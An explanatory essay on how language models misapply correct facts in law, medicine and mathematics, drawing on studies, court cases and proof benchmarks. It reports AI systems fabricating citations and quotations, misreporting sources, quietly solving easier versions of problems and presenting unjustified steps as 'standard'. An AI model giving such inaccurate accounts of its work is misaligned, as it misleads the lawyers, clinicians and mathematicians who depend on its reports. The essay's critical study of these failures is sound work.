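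Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, the tool gave no source for the claims that most needed checking.

The rates should not be taken as current or typical, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions and the products have since changed. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because LexisNexis released its successor tool, Protégé, in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel that August. Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower rate, but a commentary quoted by LLRX criticizes the vendors for relying on internal data they had not made public.

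### Wrong answers when the law is supplied

In that test, a tool could fail because it never found the right law. Mishra and colleagues ruled out this explanation by giving models the relevant rules, precedents and exceptions with each of 175 multiple-choice questions from a study guide to US civil procedure. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, all from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

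Four student annotators examined 120 answers step by step, covering 30 questions each answered by four of the models. They used three labels for errors in the premises. A factual hallucination contradicts the scenario or invents something. An irrelevant premise does not help to answer the question. A misinterpretation is much broader, covering misunderstanding a rule, leaving out part of the supplied text, making an unjustified assumption, and applying a rule incorrectly or incompletely. The models had been given the law, and among 537 steps the annotators found 115 misinterpretations but only 8 factual hallucinations.

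The conclusions had their own labels, which separated wrong conclusions based on false premises from those based on incomplete ones. A right conclusion could still be labeled faulty if its premises were false or incomplete, or if the model garbled the text of the option it chose. The published counts cover 118 of the 120 answers and include 70 wrong conclusions, 59 from false premises and 11 (16%) from premises without errors.

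Mishra and colleagues classify those 11 as "incomplete premises". They argue that if every premise is correct but the conclusion is wrong, some premise must be missing or unstated. This resembles adding "whatever is voidable is void" to the laptop argument, and it has the same drawback. The label doesn't distinguish a model that overlooked an exception from one that stated everything it needed and still drew the wrong conclusion.

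The 16% figure probably understates misapplication because a faulty step can produce a false statement that later steps rely on, as in the algebra example. A model might correctly report Marla's plans and the test for domicile, then wrongly conclude that she does not intend to remain in Denver indefinitely. The annotators would label that step a misinterpretation and the final answer a wrong conclusion from false premises, even though the model started from true facts. The misinterpretation label also covers simple misreading, so it is unknown how many of the 59 answers began this way.

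The annotators found faulty arguments behind 13 of the 48 right conclusions, and 9 of those 13 relied on a false premise. Mishra and colleagues then had GPT-4o grade all 875 answers from the five models. By its grading, GPT-4o chose the right option 73.7% of the time, but did so without any errors in its reasoning only 44.5% of the time. The gap between these two rates averaged 27 percentage points across the five models.

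That figure is probably too high. In the answers that people graded, the gap was only 10 to 17 points, depending on the model. The automatic grader also flagged 44 of the 405 steps that the annotators had passed, and one flagged step was enough to disqualify an answer. In one printed example, it marked a step as wrong for calling Marla's intent "somewhat ambiguous", although the paper itself describes her plans as ambiguous.

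The human labels have better support. Three annotators separately labelled 10 answers from Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models, and their agreement averaged 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is a small sample from a single model, but it is more than many studies of this kind report.

### What courts catch

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It includes fake citations and "other types of AI-generated arguments". The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 1,522 by the end of that month.

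The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist, defended them when challenged, and were fined $5,000. The case is famous for its fabrications, of which Charlotin counts ten, but Charlotin also counts seven misrepresentations of case law and one false quotation.

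More recent entries show a similar mixture. The main page of Charlotin's database does not give overall totals by type, but of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, 42 list fabricated material, 28 misrepresented material and 14 false quotations. Many list more than one type, and only one lists misrepresentation alone. No entry has a label for a real authority that is correctly described but does not support the argument.

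In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer had used CoCounsel, one of the newer commercial tools, to draft briefs challenging an increase in his client's sentence for leading others in drug trafficking. Every authority in question was real, but three quotations were not, and the briefs misrepresented two earlier decisions. They said that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when it had upheld it. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse the lawyer. It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline.

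The other decision, *United States v. Anthony*, shows how close misreporting can be to misapplication. The court in *Anthony* did vacate a sentence increase, but over a method of counting that had nothing to do with Farris's appeal. The briefs claimed that the court vacated the increase because there was no evidence that the defendant supervised anyone. If the briefs had described the ruling accurately and still argued that it helped Farris, the judges would have found a weak argument based on an irrelevant case, and might have rejected it without asking how the lawyer wrote it.

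For this reason, court records probably undercount misapplication. A judge who cannot find a cited case has a clear sign that something is wrong, but a misapplied rule looks like the poor arguments lawyers have always made, and losing an argument is not misconduct. In *Farris*, the judges became suspicious first because of the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", and then because of the false quotations.

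The 50 recent entries fit this explanation. Of the 28 that list misrepresentation, 26 also list fabrication, perhaps because an invented case prompts the court to read the real ones more closely. But the same pattern would appear if careless users tended to make both kinds of error in the same filing.

The database also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, though the number may be large. November 2026 coverage, linked from the page for Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), describes research in two California counties that found signs of AI use in more than a third of the year's civil lawsuits outside debt collection. Much legal advice also never reaches a court, so if the sixteen-year-old with the laptop believes the chatbot, no judge will see its mistake.

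## Medicine: accurate facts and the wrong decision for the patient

Metformin lowers blood sugar and is a common treatment for type 2 diabetes. A model that knows this might approve of the drug for a 68-year-old diabetic woman who takes 1,000 mg twice a day. But she also has severe kidney disease, which greatly increases the risk that metformin will cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) uses her case to test language models. As in the coat example, a rule that holds for most people doesn't apply to this one.

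Doctors can state the metformin exception as a threshold on a kidney test. Many clinical decisions have no such threshold, which makes it harder to tell when a model has misapplied a correct fact.

### Unjustified decisions and reasonable disagreement

*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu et al., 2025) summarizes several theories of how doctors reason. Some emphasize fast pattern recognition and others the deliberate testing of hypotheses, but in all of them a doctor starts with a first impression and revises it as information arrives. One new test result can overturn a well-supported diagnosis even when all the earlier facts remain true. This differs from deduction, where adding a premise to a valid argument cannot make it invalid.

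A drug that works may still be the wrong choice if another works as well with less risk. Guidance based on the average patient may not suit someone who is pregnant or already takes six other medicines.

In medicine, misapplication means a decision that the stated facts do not justify, even if the patient recovers. A decision can differ from an expert's without being a misapplication, because two competent doctors can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to operate now or wait if they weigh the risks differently.

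*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses doctors' ratings to separate appropriate actions from inappropriate ones. Its benchmark is built from 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Three doctors independently rated each possible action from 1 to 9. A plan should include actions that score 7 or more and leave out those that score 3 or less. Actions that score from 4 to 6 are uncertain, and a model does no harm by including them or leaving them out. The raters could also mark options, such as two equivalent antibiotics, as acceptable alternatives. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, all three ratings fell within a three-point range. However, the specialists' habits mostly reflected academic medical centres, so the scale may penalize choices that are normal elsewhere.

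Even with such a scale, the type of error can be hard to identify. In one NOHARM case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She recovered and wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised against another routine dose, because the guidance is to stop after a reaction this severe. Gemini 2.5 Pro also classified the reaction as severe and warned that another could be worse, but it recommended continuing nivolumab with protective medication and a slower infusion.

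Gemini's advice looks like misapplication because Gemini described the reaction correctly, but an unsupported premise, a missing fact or a poor weighing of the risks could each explain it. Gemini relied on the patient having no alternatives. The case as printed does not say that, and she was already taking two other melanoma drugs. The printed summary of Gemini's answer also doesn't mention the guidance to stop.

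### The eye-drop case

*KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) describes a plainer example. Qwen-R1, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on medical questions, chose fluorometholone, a steroid eye drop. Every medical fact in its steps passed the paper's check, but the steps left out safer treatments. According to the paper, ketotifen, an antihistamine drop with fewer side effects, would have been better.

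Fluorometholone is worth considering because it treats the condition, but that doesn't justify choosing it over ketotifen. A specialist might have good reasons to use the steroid in a severe case. The model's answer included none, so its decision would be unjustified even if the specialist agreed with it.

The paper nevertheless calls the model's reasoning sound, and neither of its two scores would show the gap. The knowledge index is the share of steps whose facts match medical textbooks, as judged by GPT-4o. Information gain measures how much each step reduces a second model's uncertainty about the correct answer. A low gain might show that the steps led away from the correct answer, but not whether they justified the answer the model chose.

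The fact check also covers only what the model wrote. The model did not write that ketotifen is safer, so the check cannot show whether it had learned this. It quite plausibly had not, because across five benchmarks its knowledge index averaged only 56% and it answered 38% of questions correctly. The written argument is a misapplication because its facts do not support the choice, but the underlying cause may have been a missing fact about ketotifen.

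### Testing the fact and the inference separately

Jullien and colleagues addressed this problem by pairing each reasoning question with true-or-false questions about the knowledge it required. They wrote ten examples for each of four kinds of reasoning and gave them to six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the metformin case, the main question includes the statement that the treatment should improve the woman's blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The model must decide whether her details imply the statement, contradict it or do neither. A separate true-or-false question is whether her kidney disease makes the dose unsafe.

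The models answered 91.8% of the knowledge questions correctly but only 25% of the main ones. They scored 4% on the set that includes the metformin case, where the answer depends on the drug, the dose and the patient's condition together.

This design nearly isolates misapplication, because the models could recognize facts they seemingly failed to use. But, as in the coat case, the separate question gives a hint by mentioning both the kidney disease and the acidosis.

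The answer key is a more serious problem. Jullien and colleagues define a contradiction as two statements that cannot both be true, and their key labels the woman's details and the statement about metformin a contradiction. But a drug can lower blood sugar and still be dangerous. Another set of questions reports how patients fared after taking a drug, with no comparison group, and then states that the drug worked. Such results don't prove that it worked or rule it out, so the natural answer is "neither", but the key again has "contradiction". Random guessing among three answers would score about 33%, and the models answered very consistently, so they were probably not guessing. Some of what the study counts as bad reasoning may be a defensible reading of the question.

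### Exam questions, sorted and altered

Many of the published scores for language models in medicine come from medical exams, although most exam questions test recall. Thapa and colleagues trained a program to sort the questions in 11 medical benchmarks and found that only 32.8% depended mainly on reasoning. To test whether models could abandon a mistaken first answer, they also began the model's response with a sentence that suggested a wrong option, expressed doubt and introduced further reasoning.

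| Model | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | All questions | All questions, wrong option suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 71.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 56.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| MedReason-8B | 54.9% | 41.2% | 50.4% | 24.4% |

Every model did worse on the reasoning questions, but this gap does not measure misapplication. One of those questions describes a mechanic who develops narrowed pupils and wheezing while repairing a tractor, and asks for the best treatment. A model that did not know that these signs suggest pesticide poisoning, or did not know the antidote, would fail because it lacked a fact.

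Reasoning questions are also longer, so trouble with long descriptions may explain part of the gap. A formula using only word count sorted the questions with 72% accuracy, compared with 81% for the trained program.

Suggesting a wrong option halved the score of MedReason, a small medical model, but hardly affected o4-mini. The small models' scores fell proportionally more on reasoning questions, whereas GPT-4o's fell more on knowledge questions. A misleading hint can evidently disrupt recall as well as reasoning.

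Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the options instead. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. They left the patient's details unchanged, so they argue that a model that reasons through the case should do equally well on both versions.

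Scores fell for all six models. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 93% to 84%, o3-mini from 96% to 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 81% to 43%. The other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Memorized questions could produce this result, because a model that had learned to associate a case with "Reassurance" couldn't use that association once the option was removed. But the new version may also require more knowledge, because picking "none" means ruling out every remaining option, while the original only required recognizing the right one. A model may also choose a specific treatment over "none" because exam questions usually have a specific answer. The experiment shows that high exam scores can depend on the options offered, but it can't show how often models misapplied facts they had learned.

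Some apparent errors come from the exam itself. OpenAI's o1 got 63 of 1,273 MedQA questions wrong. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) traced those 63 back to the websites that published them. Fourteen had lost a figure that the reader needed, and 12 contained ambiguities that the websites had since corrected. These 26 questions account for 41% of the errors.

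One of the ambiguous questions was about a 78-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. MedQA's original wording implied that her confusion had come on suddenly, which suggested a urinary infection that needed treatment. The corrected wording made clear that her symptoms fitted her dementia, and the right decision was not to treat. A model that recommended treatment based on the original wording may have drawn a reasonable conclusion from the facts it had.

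Liu, Liu and Wright checked only the questions that o1 got wrong, so they may have missed flawed questions among those it got right. A model that answers correctly without an essential figure may have guessed or remembered the answer. The researchers sorted the 37 remaining errors into four groups: combining information, choosing treatment, diagnosing, and foundational principles. These groups do not fully separate knowledge from its use, since a model can get a principle wrong by not knowing it or by applying it badly.

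These exam results are now mainly of historical interest. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores of 95.6% to 97.2% for GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Japan's national medical exam, which leaves few errors to study. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) describes one response, MedEvalArena, a benchmark that can be regenerated with new questions. New questions reduce the risk of memorization, but a wrong answer could still come from a missing fact.

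### Errors labelled by physicians

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), physicians attributed 64% to 72% of residual hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than to gaps in knowledge. The study defines a medical hallucination broadly, as output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative evidence in a way that could alter a clinical decision.

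The percentage is a share of errors, so it doesn't measure how often models reason badly. It also doesn't show whether the faulty reasoning started from correct facts. A model that blames a rash on a drug the patient took afterwards may have reasoned badly about cause and effect, or it may have misread a date in the notes, which would be a case of misreporting a source. A later review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, advises caution about the figure because it comes from one study and one dataset.

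Other researchers have proposed labels that separate the failures more clearly. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls medical hallucination an umbrella term and divides it into seven categories, including separate ones for false facts, bad citations and faulty reasoning chains. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* reserves "hallucination" for fabricated information, such as an invented symptom. The physicians in that study labelled the causes of wrong diagnoses separately, distinguishing a lack of knowledge from ignoring a key clue, misinterpreting one and reasoning inadequately.

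The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) has a category that nearly matches misapplication. It defines a clinical reasoning error as an invalid inference from "otherwise correctly identified medical evidence" and puts false medical facts in a separate category. By this definition, the eye-drop answer would be a reasoning error whether or not the model had learned about ketotifen.

### What a plan leaves out

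A treatment plan can be factually correct and still harm the patient by omitting an urgent test or referral. The 2026 version of NOHARM measures such omissions in 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. These figures are based on ratings of written advice, not on observed injuries to patients.

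An omission is a misapplication if the facts given to the model call for the missing action and the model treats its plan as complete. NOHARM gives the model the patient's details but not the medical knowledge needed to act on them, so a model may omit a test because it lacks that knowledge. The benchmark also counts some omissions that a doctor might not. Its automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might not treat as part of the question.

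The general-purpose models did better when the researchers asked for complete recommendations. This request was not meant to supply the missing medical knowledge, so the models had probably known some of what they left out. These omissions resemble the trivia errors that Simhi and colleagues corrected with a better instruction. The same prompt made the clinical tools worse, perhaps because developers had already tuned the tools' instructions.

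The researchers also tested ten variations of each case, using changes that specialists had chosen because they should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the medical history. Every model did worse on these, even though the relevant facts were the same. An error that appears only after an irrelevant change is unlikely to come from missing knowledge. But part of the decline may be chance, because the published comparison uses each model's worst result over a growing number of versions.

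People can also leave out information that is in front of them. In a randomized study, 101 US doctors wrote plans for NOHARM cases, some with help from GPT-5.4. They scored higher with the assistant than without AI, but often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. Adding all its suggestions would have raised their scores further. The scores don't show whether the doctors overlooked an omitted suggestion or rejected it on purpose.

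*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* provides a clearer test by supplying the missing knowledge. A model that reviewed 213 prescriptions made 42 false statements about doses, drug interactions or approved uses without added drug information, and 10 with it. Eight of those 10 concerned interactions, mostly in prescriptions that combined more than two drugs. Missing knowledge therefore explains most of the original errors. The remaining errors may come from difficulty combining facts about several drugs, or from misreading a longer text. The counts cover only warnings the model gave, so they exclude any dangerous combinations it failed to mention.

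More recent models still miss some serious illnesses. The company Cortico tested 20 models on 900 cases, 640 of them serious. Claude Opus 5.5, the highest scorer, missed 12 of the serious cases, and GPT-6 Astra missed 14. Eleven of Astra's misses were among the 25 cases of pancreatic cancer. Astra is unlikely to lack basic information about pancreatic cancer, so it may have given too little weight to the symptoms in the cases it missed.

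The reference answers could also be at fault. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* discloses that AI wrote them, partly using models that appear in the ranking, and that clinicians are still checking them. The company also excluded some cases, which turned out to be harder than the cases it kept. In an audit, 27.0% of model answers to the excluded cases were unsafe when judged against the reference, compared with 14.8% for the cases it kept, so the published scores understate how often models fail with complex patients.

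## Mathematics: true theorems used where their conditions fail

According to the extreme value theorem, a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a maximum. A closed interval includes both endpoints. Suppose a model applies the theorem to f(x) = x on the interval (0,1), which excludes its endpoints, 0 and 1. The function is continuous and the interval is bounded, so the model concludes that f has a maximum there.

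The function has no maximum on this interval. For any x in the interval, (x + 1)/2 lies halfway between x and 1, so it is also in the interval and the function is larger there. The theorem and the model's premises about the function are true, but the theorem doesn't apply because it requires a closed interval and this one isn't closed.

A small change of wording would change the type of error, as it did with the seventeen-year-old's coat. If the model had written that every continuous function on a bounded interval has a maximum, the premise would be false, but the conclusion would follow from it. If the model had attributed that version to a textbook that states the theorem correctly, it would also have misreported a source.

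These failures are easier to isolate in mathematics than in law or medicine because a theorem states all its conditions. An interval either contains its endpoints or it doesn't, whereas a court might have to decide whether a winter coat legally counts as a "necessary". A proof must also make its conclusion certain, so one counterexample shows that an inference is invalid. In medicine, one patient who does badly on a drug doesn't show that the doctor was wrong to prescribe it.

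As in the coat case, the cause of an error can still be unclear. A model that writes only "by the extreme value theorem, f has a maximum" may have forgotten the condition or failed to check it. But asking the model to state the theorem in a new conversation gives it less of a hint than asking about necessaries did, because the model had already named the theorem.

Some models seem to choose a theorem based on the wording of the problem. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) reports that the phrase "right triangle" often led models to apply Pythagoras's theorem to a triangle with no 90° angle. However, a problem that calls such a triangle right-angled contradicts itself, so the models may have relied on the label rather than the angles. The paper also describes models that chose the correct theorem but applied its conclusion to the wrong part of the figure.

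### Correct answers with invalid proofs

The faulty argument about (0,1) can also lead to a true conclusion. The function x(1 − x) has a maximum of 1/4 on that interval, at x = 1/2. A model that infers that a maximum exists because the function is continuous on a bounded interval is correct, but its argument is invalid because the same reasoning would apply to f(x) = x, which has no maximum on (0,1). If the model then found the value 1/4, it would receive full marks on a test graded only on the value.

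Many mathematics benchmarks score only the final answer, because a program can check it. One is FrontierMath, which Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) as a set of expert-level problems with short numerical or symbolic answers. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. A model could hardly reach that score by guessing, so its methods must usually work. The score doesn't show how often a referee would accept the written argument as a proof, because the benchmark doesn't require one.

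Models have scored lower when they had to write proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of a doctoral qualifying exam, and graded the whole argument. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones, well below its score on HMMT, a student contest with short answers. Besides the stricter grading, the more advanced subject matter probably explains part of the gap, because GPT-5.5 also did much better on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs.

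Of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, 41 pursued the wrong goal or misread the problem. Another 26 were labeled reasoning errors, which cover false mathematical claims, miscalculations and logical leaps. Only 12 were labeled "assumption errors", which include unsupported premises and misapplied theorems, so misapplied theorems account for at most 13% of the failures under these labels. The true share could be higher, because each proof got only one label and some logical leaps are also misapplied theorems.

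The grader was a trained model. On proofs it had not seen in training, it rejected about 21% of valid ones and accepted 15% of invalid ones. Grading proofs measures the right thing, but it is less reliable than using a program to compare two numbers.

### Four kinds of failure in First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems they have solved but not published. Its first batch, in February 2026, had ten problems, and the strongest public models failed on nearly all of them. Unreleased and specialized systems did better. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports about five correct solutions from an internal OpenAI model and six accepted solutions from Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia.

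The mathematicians who set the problems described what went wrong in the public models' attempts. In June 2026, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee sorted these descriptions into four failure modes.

*Citation fabrication* means inventing a paper, an attribution or a lemma (a smaller result used within a larger proof). On a topology question, several attempts credited nonexistent lemmas to real mathematicians, and at least one seems to have cited an invented paper. The category also includes misreported sources, since a model can credit an invented lemma to a real paper.

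*Premise smuggling* means asserting an important claim without proof or citation, as though it were common knowledge. In one case, the model had to determine whether a certain probability measure and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. It answered yes, starting from the claim that the original measure is equivalent to a simpler one, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false in three dimensions, the case in question. The rest of the argument followed correctly, so the error was a false premise and not a misapplication.

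In *silent problem reformulation*, the model solves an easier problem and presents the result as an answer to the original. One problem required a random process with a particular long-run distribution and prohibited using that distribution to define the process's steps, but the model used it to define them. A model would make the same error with the extreme value theorem if it changed the interval from (0,1) to [0,1] and then correctly proved that f(x) = x has a maximum there.

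A *local-to-global compatibility gap* occurs when a model proves something about each small part of an object and assumes the parts fit together. On a geometry question, the model showed how to smooth a surface near each corner but never checked that the adjustments agreed where they overlapped. This error comes closest to misapplication, because the local results were correct but did not prove the conclusion about the whole surface.

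### An audit of eight proofs

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then examined eight new proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those First Proof had tested, and all eight failed. They chose three of the ten questions because the earlier attempts had shown invented citations or smuggled premises. They ran each question three times and lost one run to a usage limit.

The audit confirmed no fabricated citations, but some of the citations may still be wrong. A program matched 16 of the 22 citations to papers online and could not settle the other six. It needed only one shared surname to accept a match, and in one case it matched a genuine work on number theory to a paper about gravitational waves.

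In all eight proofs, the model asserted at least one essential claim without justification. Four proofs signaled the gap with a phrase such as "standard argument". In the other four, the model used a real theorem or formula outside the setting where it holds, without drawing attention to it. One of these proofs applied an integral formula to a problem with an extra factor, but the theorem behind the formula covers only the case without that factor. This is the same error as using the extreme value theorem on an open interval.

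These proportions are weak evidence about models in general, because the sample is tiny, one person judged the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was already weak by the standards of mid-2026. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee note that invented citations were more prominent among the stronger models' failures in First Proof. They suspect, but did not test, that stronger models also misuse real theorems more often than they assert false ones, because those models can recall more theorems.

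An unjustified claim can also be true. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution that relied on a supposed fact about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independence. The solution cited two papers for this fact, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. A reviewer who checks only whether each statement is true would accept that step, even though the proof is incomplete without a justification for it.

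### What referees found in stronger models' proofs

For the second batch, First Proof ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses on ten new problems. A harness is a program that calls a model many times to plan, write and check a proof. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution needed no more than minor revisions.

One rejected solution misapplied a true theorem about Möbius bands, which are strips given a half twist and joined at the ends. Richard Schwartz had proved that a paper strip must be at least √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form one. His theorem is about paper, which bends but doesn't stretch, while the problem concerned bands whose triangular pieces can change shape. The solution treated the theorem as if it covered "any embedded ruled Moebius band".

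Taken literally, that phrase overstates what Schwartz proved. If the solution had quoted the theorem exactly but applied it to the same bands, the error would have been a misapplication, and the referees could have made the same objection.

In another error, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a result as holding everywhere when the source established it only *almost* everywhere, meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero. The proof required the result to hold at every point. According to the summary of the referees' reports, a non-expert would have trouble finding this mistake.

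The same model also quoted a theorem from a real paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The invented theorem was essentially the result the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was trivial. Guth had a proof of that result, so the theorem was presumably true, and the conclusion followed from it. The argument was therefore sound in the logician's sense, but it was worthless as a proof because it assumed what it was supposed to show.

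The referees flagged at least one incorrect citation in 12 of the 39 solutions. In another 11, they flagged only missing citations. Half of the 12 came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the only system without a harness. "Incorrect" covers invented sources, sources that do not support the claim and simple misattributions, so the count doesn't distinguish fabrication from misreporting.

Some of these errors were easy to repair. One solution cited a 1930 paper for a smooth version of a construction, but the version in that paper was less smooth. The referees asked only for minor revisions, because citing a 1977 paper that has the smooth version would fix the proof.

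### Invented and misreported theorems

An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, found similar citation errors while building a system of AI agents that plan, write and check proofs. Without a dedicated citation checker, a "high percentage" of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 were faulty.

Some of these errors were fabrications, including invented theorems and nonexistent web addresses. In others, the model cited a real work that did not contain the claimed statement. The paper also lists incorrect attributions, which could involve either problem. It gives no figure for any of these errors, so it shows that strong models both invented and misreported results, but not which they did more often.

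QED's developers also saw reasoning failures. Models skipped the hardest step with a phrase such as "it is straightforward to verify" but wrote out routine steps at length. The First Proof referees made the same complaint. Models also changed the problem, for example by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case. The resulting proof could be correct, with accurate citations, but it would not answer the original question.

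A correct proof can cite the wrong source. Liu describes an agent running on GPT-5.5 that answered an open question about algebraic groups in 44 minutes. The agent had to quote every outside theorem in full, but the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. It instead cited a related theorem from a survey on one author's website. The cited theorem was true, but the survey's statement left out the part the proof required, so it did not justify the step.

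### Errors that remain in late 2026

AI systems have since proved much harder results. Liu lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial maps have inverses. A researcher at Anthropic found the counterexample with Claude in July 2026. The same researcher, also with Claude, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Liu reports that the researcher announced the proof on 20 November and released it as code for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically.

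Errors still occur in proofs at this level. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Liu attributes the three withdrawals to a sign error, which is a mistake in calculation rather than a theorem used where its conditions fail.

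First Proof's third batch, which also had ten problems, tested newer models. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written each solution. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra and other models, solved nine. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, explains that a solution could pass despite minor errors that were easy to correct.

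Citations were weaker than the mathematics. First Proof (2026) reported that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so at least three of its seven correct solutions did not. ProofCouncil raised the number to seven. But citations can be inadequate because they omit earlier work, so these figures don't show how often a model cited a source for something the source doesn't contain. The totals also don't show whether Astra's three failed solutions misapplied a theorem, relied on a false one or failed for another reason.

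Liu reports that OSVerify, an AI tool Liu helped develop, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. Liu does not sort the mistakes by type, and a tool's developers have a reason to publicize its successes. The main conclusions of all eleven preprints survived revision, so a grader who checked only those conclusions would have found no errors.

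## What training changes

Much of the training that teaches models to reason grades only the final answer, so it can reward a misuse of the extreme value theorem that happens to give the right value, as in the x(1 − x) example.

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They then adjust its behaviour in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

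### What each method rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every word in the example answer, so a model trained on an example with a bad step learns that step too. Developers often build the examples by having a model write solutions and keeping the ones that reach the correct conclusion, even if the argument for it is bad.

RL often uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer and is typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an "advantage":

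advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at finding the maximum of x(1 − x), and four reach the correct answer, 1/4. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Li and Ng (2025) explain in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that most methods apply an attempt's advantage to every word in it. A sentence that misuses a theorem therefore gets +1 if the final answer is right, while one that states the theorem correctly gets −1 if the model later makes an arithmetic mistake that leads to a wrong answer.

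Outcome rewards still discourage some bad reasoning. The same misuse of the theorem gives a wrong answer for f(x) = x, so training on enough such problems would penalize it. Bad steps are most likely to survive training when they rarely change the final answer.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, show that training can produce more right answers without visibly better reasoning. They used RL to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, on trivia questions, and rewarded the final answer and its format but not the reasoning. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new questions from the same set, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The written reasoning did not look consistently better, and the trained model often reached the right answer sooner. That may be fine for trivia, where any reasoning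 that leads the model to recall the fact will do, but in a legal or mathematical argument the steps have to support the conclusion.

### Why scoring encourages guessing

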